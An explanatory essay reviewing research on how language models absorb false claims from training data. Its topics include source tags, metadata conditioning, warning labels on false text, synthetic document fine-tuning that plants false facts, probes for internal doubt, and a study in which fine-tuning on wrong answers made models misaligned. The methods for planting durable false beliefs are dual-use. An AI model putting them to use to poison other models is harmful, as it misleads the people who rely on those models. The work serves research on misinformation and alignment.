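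They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Some training texts were questions and answers about an alias, such as what "xyz" did for a living (she was a queen). Others were definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a real name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". There were two tags, each a random string of six characters that stood for a source. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. For example, the unreliable tag might link an alias to Socrates when, according to the answers, that person lived in the United Kingdom.

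In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. This stage contained no questions, so only the tag indicated whether a definition was worth believing. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. But when the researchers asked about the new people, it relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs with different aliases and tags.

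The two stages resemble the steps of truth discovery. In the first, the model learns how well each source's claims fit the rest of the text. In the second, it gives more weight to new claims from the better source. But it kept absorbing the other source's claims, and even in the first stage, false definitions slightly lowered its accuracy on questions about the same aliases.

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted those false definitions. A model can therefore absorb a falsehood from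 a source with a good record, and may learn little from a true claim by a disreputable one.

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be partly because the task requires background knowledge, such as where Socrates lived, which smaller models may lack. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, and more weakly in a tiny language model that the researchers trained from scratch. They also report it for T5, a model with a different design, but in their appendix the effect is unclear in some T5 runs and seems absent in others.

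An unexplained result makes it harder to call this trust. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. It may have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one, but that wouldn't explain why it did better with an unknown source than with a proven one. In another version of the experiment, where the model trained on both stages' texts together, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

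Krasheninnikov and colleagues partly explain this by how training adjusts the model's parameters. After the first stage, the adjustment for a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the adjustments for the matching questions and answers than it was with the other tag, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. Probes of the model's activity as it answered usually couldn't identify which tag had come with an alias. The model therefore probably doesn't look up the source when answering, and the tag seems to matter mainly during learning.

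The effect weakened as each training step included more examples, and it almost disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. The models also learned less overall in those runs, so the cause is uncertain. But large models train on a lot of text in each step, so it is unclear whether the effect is strong enough to matter in pretraining.

Later work has interpreted the result without repeating the experiment. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains the result as inference to a hidden cause, in which the model infers that a source is reliable from the facts its claims imply. It also credits Berglund and colleagues' 2023 work with a similar finding. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets and call for a test on the text that real models train on. They also warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could make a bad source look consistent, the same weakness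 as in the copied guidebook example.

### Attaching the address

A web address could serve as the tag in a real corpus. Most corpora come from web crawls, so developers usually have the address already and can easily attach it to each page. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document starts with its site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10% leaves the names out, because a model trained only on tagged pages does worse on untagged text.

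Including web addresses can make training much more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that models trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and labels for a page's topic and format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that such labels can help if they are detailed enough. Placing detailed labels before the text also reduced the training needed by 40 billion tokens.

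Faster learning doesn't show that a model is better at judging sources. Knowing a page's address helps a model predict the page's subject, style and opinions, which lowers the loss whether or not the page is accurate. For example, the address of a conspiracy site makes its next claim easier to predict. To show that addresses protect against misinformation, someone would have to plant the same false claims on sites with good and bad records for accuracy and compare how much the model absorbs from each.

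Detailed information worked better than coarse labels, which seems useful. A model given only "high quality" or "low quality" labels depends on the curator's grade, but one given the site's name could learn that the site is good on chemistry and poor on diets.

### Authors who tend to tell the truth

Users rarely attach a web address to their questions, so a model has to infer from the wording what kind of author would answer. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group authors by shared features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. If truthful authors resemble one another, a model can represent them as a type, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. It can then answer as that type of author would, even on a subject where it has read few reliable texts.

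They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA. A probe that read the model's activity after the question, but before the answer, predicted whether the answer would be true. Its F1 score was about 0.65, better than chance but far from reliable. This result suggests that the question's wording already pushes the model toward a more or less truthful kind of answer.

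They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. An automatic judge rated 74% of its answers true, up from 39%, and human graders rated 58% true, up from 32%. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. The training and test questions had little factual overlap. For instance, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality provides no information about whether one cold day disproves climate change. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

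The model might have learned patterns in TruthfulQA's questions rather than truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and later work found more such patterns. On 83 misconception questions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised the share of true answers only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so its effect carried over more clearly.

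A simulation by Joshi and colleagues gives some support to the idea that such groups come from the corpus. They trained small models on equations by four imaginary authors. The equations used invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, two authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and the other two at most 20%. In another, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group was reliable on all of them. Probes were better at predicting whether the model's next answer would be true when the corpus contained a reliable group.

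This kind of judgement therefore depends on the text that curators choose, and it has the same weaknesses as filters that select text by style or authority.

### Putting a warning on false text

If a model can learn from clues about the source, a developer might keep false documents in the corpus and label them as false, so that the model learns both that the claims exist and that they are wrong. But *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) found that such labels hardly work in fine-tuning, confirming an effect that Mayne and colleagues had named Negation Neglect earlier that year.

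One test used about 10,000 generated documents written as if the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In the labelled version, strongly worded notes before and after each document stated that its contents were entirely untrue. Models correctly interpret such notes in a prompt, but after training on the labelled documents, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, mostly answered as if Sheeran had won.

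The table shows how often the model treated planted claims as false when asked about them. The other tests were about an invented dentist, 24 invented novelists, and 50 invented people and things from different fields.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Ordinary, with labels | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Edited gradients, no labels | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

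Penman puts the overall success rate at about 9% with labels. The four results without labels average 15%, so there is no sign that the warnings helped.

Penman suggests that the warning may be too short compared with the document. This is plausible because the loss trains the model to predict every sentence about Sheeran's training and victory, and each one makes those words more probable. A few sentences of warning can't offset this unless the model learns to treat everything after a warning differently.

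The random tags worked better than the warning in the Sheeran documents because other training text depended on them. Thousands of answers contradicted the definitions with the unreliable tag, so learning what the tag meant helped the model predict those answers. The model could predict the Sheeran story well without using the warning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried the plain words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions on questions that asked for a name, but not on questions about facts such as where the person had lived.

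The edited-gradient method in the table's last row, called Goggles, changes the training step instead of the text. As the model trains on a document, small extra networks edit the gradient, which is the set of parameter adjustments computed in a training step. To train these networks, Penman first had the same model answer questions with a prompt explaining that the documents were fictional. The networks learned to edit the gradients so that a model trained on the documents without any such warning would give similar answers. The networks then worked on new documents without further training.

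Penman reports a success rate of about 91%, though the four results in the table average 88%. The model retained the content of the stories but described them as fiction. Its scores on TruthfulQA and a hard science test stayed about the same.

The evidence so far comes only from fine-tuning one model by training a small add-on to it. The effect also disappears if the later training uses smaller steps than Penman used to train the networks. A simpler method trains the model directly to match the answers it gives when told that the documents are fictional. It did about as well as Goggles on the Sheeran test and better on the dentist test, scoring 100% against 76%, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject.

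### Training on the correction

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, report much better results from labelled falsehoods. They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had debunked, and paired each with a correction. They then fine-tuned four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of these pairs (5% of the examples) and 30,609 ordinary questions with correct answers.

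The average rejection rate for 200 false claims that were not in the training set rose from 46% to 76%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40% to 53%. Some of the benefit carried over to new subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political claims. Adding more pairs brought little further improvement. Raising their share from 10% to 20% increased one model's rejection rate by only 1.5 points and lowered its MMLU score by 1.9.

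Raza and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the same models before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the 30,609 ordinary questions in the training data. They could have tested this by also fine-tuning the models without the false claims. They also don't report how often the models rejected true claims. A model that called everything false would score 100% on their main test, and they list excessive refusal as a risk.

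Their result is compatible with Penman's because the two designs teach a model different things. The labelled documents teach it to continue a false story at length, with a warning nearby, whereas Raza and colleagues' pairs teach it to answer a short false claim with a correction. Raza and colleagues also used claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. The models rejected nearly half of these before any fine-tuning, so some of the training may have strengthened knowledge they already had, whereas Qwen had no prior knowledge of the invented dentist and novelists.

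A direct comparison would train one model on the same new claims in both formats, with equal amounts of text. Until someone runs that test, a curator who wants to keep a hoax in the corpus has more reason to rewrite it as a debunking article than to add a warning at the top. Rewriting and Goggles both require someone to identify the false text first, which is also the hardest part of filtering. A model that learned from a source's record could discount false claims that no curator had found, but so far the evidence for this comes from random tags and invented aliases.

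## Whether a model can detect a false belief it already holds

Some false claims will get past both the filters and what a model has learned about its sources. Once a model has absorbed one, its judgement can help only if the model can use the rest of its knowledge to find the mistake.

According to the circularity objection, a model can't detect a false belief it already holds because it learned its standard for judging claims from the same corpus as the mistake. A model trained on 1975 medical textbooks would probably have found the bacterial theory of ulcers implausible, and reasoning for longer would mostly have brought up more of what those textbooks contain.

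A learner can test one belief against its others, which is how people sometimes correct what they learned at school. A model that has absorbed the claim that cakes bake at 450°F may still know many recipes that use 350°F. The objection that a model can't detect a false belief it already holds is therefore too broad. Whether it can depends on how much of its other knowledge conflicts with the falsehood, and on whether it ever compares the two.

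### Twenty-four planted facts

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting false facts in a model and then pressing it to find the errors. The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that take a claim for granted. For each of 24 false facts, they described a world in which the fact was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and research papers. The researchers mixed these with as many ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on one fact at a time.

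The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of a planted claim | What the model knows against it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | News reports |
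| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic physics |

Slocum and colleagues wanted to measure belief depth, or how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. A deeply held claim should affect the model's work on related tasks, survive criticism, and resemble true statements in the model's internal activity.

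In the related tasks, the researchers never asked about the claim directly. To test the cake claim, for example, they asked for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth. The planted facts usually affected the answers, though the egregious ones had less effect on practical tasks. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

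### Asking the model to look again

The researchers then tried to get the models to notice the errors. Telling a model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asking it to answer from common sense and first principles lowered its belief in the planted facts only slightly. When asked to find the mistakes in a passage that assumed its planted fact, a model usually missed them unless the fact was among the least plausible. The researchers also had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the planted fact over four turns of conversation. Most models kept the belief, and they often tried to persuade Claude with details from the false documents.

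For comparison, Slocum and colleagues gave an ordinary model a prompt that argued persuasively for the same facts. That model also used the facts in related tasks, but it often gave them up under pressure. The tests can therefore detect when a model is merely going along with a claim, which makes the survival of the planted facts stronger evidence of belief.

The egregious false facts were less stable. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that contained it. The model had enough knowledge to catch the mistake, but applied that knowledge only when asked to look for errors.

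Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken false beliefs planted in a model. Slocum and colleagues planted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. In one they asked for up to 30 steps of thought, and in another they asked it to think as if it had a full working day. They also told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts. The model switched between the truth and the falsehood partway through in at most 10% of cases, and when the falsehood was more plausible, it usually switched away from the truth. On the cake question, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

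The reasoning in these tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens, because the model only repeated itself after that. Newer reasoning models can reason productively for much longer, so this result may not apply to them. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training methods of the time gave models no incentive to question settled beliefs.

Larger models were no better at resisting the planted facts. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in them stayed level or rose with size, and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series it was strongest in the largest model. This counts against the premise that judgement grows with capability, at least for claims a model has already absorbed. A larger model learns more from the same text, true or false. The trend could still reverse. In a forum discussion of *Negation neglect*, a commenter argued that planting beliefs works for somewhat surprising reasons and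 is therefore less likely to keep working on future models.

### Judging the documents themselves

When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model how realistic the documents looked, it rated those on many subjects as highly artificial. It still absorbed the planted facts when trained on them. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference, so the learned distrust of bad sources that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found did not show up here.

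After training, the models rated documents about their own planted fact as more realistic than the original model had. For some of the plausible facts, they rated the generated documents as more realistic than a sample of real web pages. This is an example of the circularity objection, because training on the false text changed the standard the model used to judge it.

### Looking for doubt inside the model

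A model might keep some internal record that a planted claim is false, even if its answers don't show it. To look for one, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the planted claims. The probe mostly classified the planted claims as true and the real facts as false, except when the claims were egregious errors.

In a harder test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to tell false statements from true ones. They tested each probe on a subject it had not seen in training. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

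A probe may detect a falsehood even if the model doesn't doubt it. For example, the generated documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and a probe could pick up traces of those words. The probes also learned from statements that the researchers had already labelled true or false. A model examining its own beliefs has no such labels, so it has to rely on the beliefs it is trying to check.

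Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each. To look for signs of doubt, they used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. These words appeared when a model processed a false claim it had not been trained on, but not when it processed its own planted fact. A model can therefore detect other false claims and still miss the one it has absorbed.

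Sutradhar and Roger also asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a river they had made up. The models with a single planted fact had lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, though their scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. If real misinformation has the same effect, a developer can't assume that a model that absorbs false beliefs will keep its judgement intact.

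### Belief, pretence and context

It is hard to be sure that any of these models believes its planted fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the model may be playing a role, or may treat the claim as true only in some contexts, and that training on synthetic documents doesn't rule out either possibility.

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that the models are not just pretending to believe false facts. When they prompted an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They also fine-tuned models on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, and the belief disappeared once they removed the instruction. Plain warnings that the documents were false had no such effect except on the egregious facts, much as in Penman's tests.

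The more serious worry is that a model may express a belief in one context and not in another. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) say they repeatedly found this at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their models could recite a planted fact when asked, but often ignored it in later tasks. For example, a general document saying that European regulators prefer cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrites code. Documents about the particular kind of code being rewritten worked better. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap between a model's answers and its choices in a game.

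### Where the model's other knowledge helps

These experiments weaken the case for judgement more than the case for curation. Real misinformation usually resembles the plausible grades of falsehood, such as an exaggerated number of arson arrests or a fake trial of a real drug. The falsehoods a model could detect in itself are also the ones a filter would find most easily.

But the model's other knowledge provided some protection. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each false answer before training. On most of their tests, this explained nearly 60% of the variation in how firmly the model held the false belief afterwards. So a curator who can't remove every false claim about a drug could still make those claims harder to absorb by keeping plenty of accurate text on related subjects.

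As in other fine-tuning experiments, the conditions favoured the falsehoods, since each model's training ended with tens of thousands of documents supporting one claim. The models also had to rely on their own knowledge because they could not run experiments or consult records.

### Fine-tuning on what a model already believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports the strongest result in favour of a model's own judgement. In part of that work, researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies, using filtered versions of either the opening sections of Wikipedia articles or biographies the model had written itself. They then had it write biographies of 932 other people and used an automatic checker to compare the claims with Wikipedia.

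They compared two main ways to decide which claims to keep. One kept claims that a Wikipedia article supported. The other kept claims that Mistral seemed to treat as true, based on a probe of its internal activity. They also kept some claims at random to see how much of any improvement came from shorter training texts.

| Fine-tuning text | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Claims per answer | Refusals |
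|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe gave the best results even though the text it selected was less accurate than the text filtered against Wikipedia. The researchers think the reason is familiarity. When a model trains on a true claim it knows nothing about, it learns to make statements without the knowledge behind them, and it later does the same with false claims. In line with this, the probe's advantage was generally greatest for people and subjects that appear rarely in web text. The probe also gave the best results for the two other models and in the two other subjects,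 medical terms and plots of books and films, though in one case its lead was only a tenth of a point.

Much of the improvement over the untrained model came from writing less. Even the random filter raised the share of supported claims by almost 24 points. The untrained model made about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per answer. The best fine-tuned version made about 8 supported and 2.5 unsupported claims, and refused to answer nearly a third of the time. A reader who wants a reliable biography would probably accept that tradeoff, but the model hasn't gained any knowledge.

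The probe also depended on reference documents. The researchers trained it on claims about 250 other people, which the automatic checker had labeled by comparing them with Wikipedia. The fine-tuning set was much larger, covering 7,207 people, and models fine-tuned in one subject also became more accurate in the others. So the method needed outside evidence, but only a small amount.

The study also concerns hallucination rather than misinformation. A model's internal activity may differ between making up a birthday and recalling one, and a probe could detect that difference. But a falsehood copied from training data can look like any other memory. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe classified most planted claims as true and the real facts as false. A filter based on such a probe would probably keep the falsehood and delete the correction, though neither study tested this.

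### Training a model against its beliefs

If a model still holds the true belief, training it to state the opposite can have side effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the lowest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

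None of the answers was harmful in itself, but the models became misaligned, meaning they gave harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. After training on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. The models also wrote wrong answers to new questions. But when they had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, they still gave the right one a higher probability.

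Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models false versions of 12 recent events in two ways. Some training answers came from a model told to assert the false version, and others came from a model that had read a coherent account of a world in which that version was true. The coherent account produced deeper belief and, for 11 of the 12 events, less misalignment. With the first kind of training, the more a model's internal activity still favoured the truth, the more misaligned it was. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

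This makes coherent misinformation harder to notice. A developer who watches for strange behaviour is more likely to catch a falsehood that the model states but doubts than one it fully accepts. Filtering the text wouldn't have helped much, because two automatic screens for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset.

The finding could also matter for people who try to correct a model, because an accurate correction contradicts a falsehood the model has absorbed, just as a lie contradicts a true belief. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this concern about updating models with new facts, but they tested only false claims. They fine-tuned on questions and answers and did not try synthetic documents or full retraining. A correlation also can't establish that the inner conflict causes the misbehaviour.

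### Letting a model clean its own corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed a more ambitious use of a model's judgement. His company xAI would have the next version of its chatbot, Grok, "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*.

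A model may be able to detect some of its false beliefs, because it can read far more than any team of curators and compare pages that no single person would read together. How well this works depends on which errors the model shares with the corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A judge removes 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. That leaves 20 false claims and 855 true ones, so the false share falls from 10% to 2.3%. But if the judge has absorbed all 100 false claims, it removes none of them and still removes 45 true ones, so the false share rises to 100 out of 955, or about 10.5%.

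Repeating the process doesn't solve this. The table is based on the generous assumption that each new pass catches 80% of the remaining errors the judge doesn't share.

| False claims that the judge shares | Before cleaning | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Half | 10% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| All | 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 11.5% |

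In the bottom row, the judge would find no errors in the cleaned corpus, even though more than a tenth of the claims would be false. A second model would help only with errors it doesn't share with the judge, and models from different companies train on much of the same web. An external check avoids this limit because it doesn't depend on the corpus.

Rewriting is riskier than deleting. If the judge replaces each claim it flags with its own version, the 45 true claims it wrongly flags become false. Even if it corrects every real error it flags, 65 of the 1,000 claims (6.5%) will be false, compared with 2.3% after deletion. "Adding missing information" also gives the model more opportunities to make things up.

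The Decoder objects mainly to who would control the process. Musk asked users of X, his social network, to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true. In February 2025, an xAI employee had changed Grok's instructions so that it ignored sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed the change and said the employee had made it without authorisation. The Decoder expects the new training to push Grok further toward its owner's opinions.

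That prediction comes from an article critical of the company, but collecting facts this way is a problem even if everyone involved is honest and the owner has no political aims. People who follow the same account are likely to share some mistakes, so their contributions could add errors that agree with one another.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and, that October, Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Such an encyclopedia could serve as part of a rewritten corpus, but publishing it doesn't show that xAI has rewritten its training data as Musk described or trained a model on the result.

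How xAI retrained Grok would also matter. Training an existing model further on claims it disbelieves could cause the side effects that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found. A model trained from scratch on the new corpus would have no earlier belief to contradict. But if the rewriting had removed a true claim everywhere, the new model couldn't check the rewritten version against the original.

### Rephrasing without correcting

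Other developers already use models to rewrite web text, with a more modest aim. They usually give a model a web page and tell it to keep the information but change the format, as the blog post *Synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators* explains. One open dataset made this way, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a model on how documents in a corpus relate to one another, then using it to write a large new corpus for further training.

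Rephrasing avoids giving one model the power to decide what is true, but it also preserves errors. If a developer rephrases every page the same number of times and the model follows its instructions perfectly, a corpus in which 10% of claims are false will still have 10% false claims afterwards.

Rephrasing could even make the errors take hold more firmly. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of false documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had produced them. More variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but it greatly increased how often the model used the false fact in related tasks. Rephrasing a page as a lesson, a dialogue and a set of exam questions provides the same kind of variety. None of these studies tested whether rephrasing a real hoax has this effect, but a developer who plans to rephrase a corpus has good reason to look for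 false claims first.

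## Whether a capable system can outgrow a poor starting corpus

A model that cleans its own corpus can't remove the errors it shares with that corpus. Yet people have often rejected theories that all their teachers believed, without error-free sources to learn from. If AI systems can do the same, the quality of the starting corpus should matter less as they become more capable.

A model could outgrow its corpus in three ways. It could average out its sources' errors and become more accurate than any of them. It could combine scattered knowledge to answer questions that no single author could. Or it could replace a false theory that nearly all its sources share, such as the theory that stress causes stomach ulcers. Researchers have demonstrated the first two in controlled experiments, but a model could do both very well and still fail at the third.

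### Beating the players it learned from

Chess provides a good test of averaging because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models never saw a board or received the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

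At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The gain depended on the low temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every source answers every kind of question equally often, a model that copies the frequencies in its data is only as good as its sources' average, so it can't outperform the best of them. Always choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote, and weak players' blunders mostly differ from one another, so they tend to be outvoted. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

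The third model did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger group's moves varied less, which suggests that its players shared more of their remaining mistakes. They liken a 1000-rated player to a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but say the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They also warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

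### Combining what different people know

Real authors don't write equally often about everything. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show that a model can benefit from this even when a majority vote would fail. For two authors, a and b, they prove that a model copying the frequencies can beat both only if

average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0.

Here r is how well an author answers a question, and g is the author's share of the text on that question. On the whole, authors must write more about what they know better.

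Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, a model trained to imitate their writing is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If each writes half the text on both fields, it is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on the other's field, it is right only 42% of the time. Misinformation often resembles this last case, since people who sell a miracle diet may write far more about it than nutritionists do.

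Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated experts who wrote about a made-up world, so that the model couldn't have learned the facts beforehand. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy approached 100%. But the experts' mistakes still seem to have been random, so the test doesn't show how accurate a model would be when all the non-experts share one misconception.

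The hardest test used questions that no expert could answer alone. For example, one expert might know where a novelist was born and another who founded that town, and the model would be asked who founded the novelist's birthplace. A model with about 1 billion parameters learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Writing out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%. Newer, larger models may well do better.

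The experts in that test made no mistakes. In a poor corpus, errors compound as a model combines facts. If each of two facts has an 80% chance of being right, both are right only 64% of the time.

According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the historian Mark Humphries used GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, to combine real sources and identify the maker of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. The model named a French aristocrat and located a travel journal of his, which a 2014 doctoral dissertation had cited. Humphries then confirmed the match by comparing the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey.

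Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model finds something its sources don't contain, even in pieces. Replacing a theory that everybody accepts can require such a discovery.

### Rebuilding the ship

Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Protocol Sentences*, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath argued that science can't start from a set of perfectly secure statements: "We are like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea". In another version, quoted on the web page *Otto Neurath, 1882–1945*, the sailors must replace each beam as soon as they remove it, while the rest of the ship supports them. They can change the whole ship using old beams and driftwood, but only gradually.

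This is a good answer to the strongest form of the circularity objection, because no particular false belief has to be permanent. But Neurath's sailors also have driftwood from outside the ship. If they had only rotten timber, they could rearrange it for years without making the ship any safer.

A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives more exact conditions. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes two people who start with different opinions, watch the same stream of data indefinitely, and update by the rules of probability. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their forecasts of all future data will almost certainly converge. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) summarises the condition as agreement on "what events are possible".

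That condition is stricter than it sounds. One person might be certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, while another is certain that it's 60%. Both accept that any run of heads and tails could happen, but each gives zero probability to the other's long-run average, so they will never agree, however many tosses they watch. If each had given the other's view even a 1% chance, they would come to agree after enough tosses.

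The larger problem for a language model is that the theorem is about forecasts of the data, and in pretraining the data is text. A learner that meets every condition will end up correctly predicting what people write, including the legend about full-moon apples. Learners that converge on shared evidence will therefore reach the truth about apples only if that evidence depends on how long apples keep.

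### How much evidence it takes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows how fast a learner could recover from a bad start. After each new observation, the learner multiplies its odds that a claim is true by the ratio of how likely the observation is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false.

A poor corpus might leave a learner with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a true claim. If the learner then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds in favour are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the claim slightly more likely than not. Ten more such observations would raise the odds to about 1,049 to 1 in its favour. The table compares the first ten observations with ten items of other kinds.

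| Ten new items | Factor for each | Odds on the true claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | 2 | 1.02 to 1 in favour |
| Ten reports of the same observation | 2 for the first, 1 for the rest | 500 to 1 against |
| Pages that would read the same whether or not the claim is true | 1 | 1,000 to 1 against |
| The same pages, if the learner mistakes each one for evidence against the claim | ½ | 1,024,000 to 1 against |

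A bad starting point is therefore quite easy to overcome with the right evidence, but even a million pages won't help if they lack that evidence. Thinking about the same pages for longer adds no evidence either, which may be part of why planted beliefs survived extra reasoning.

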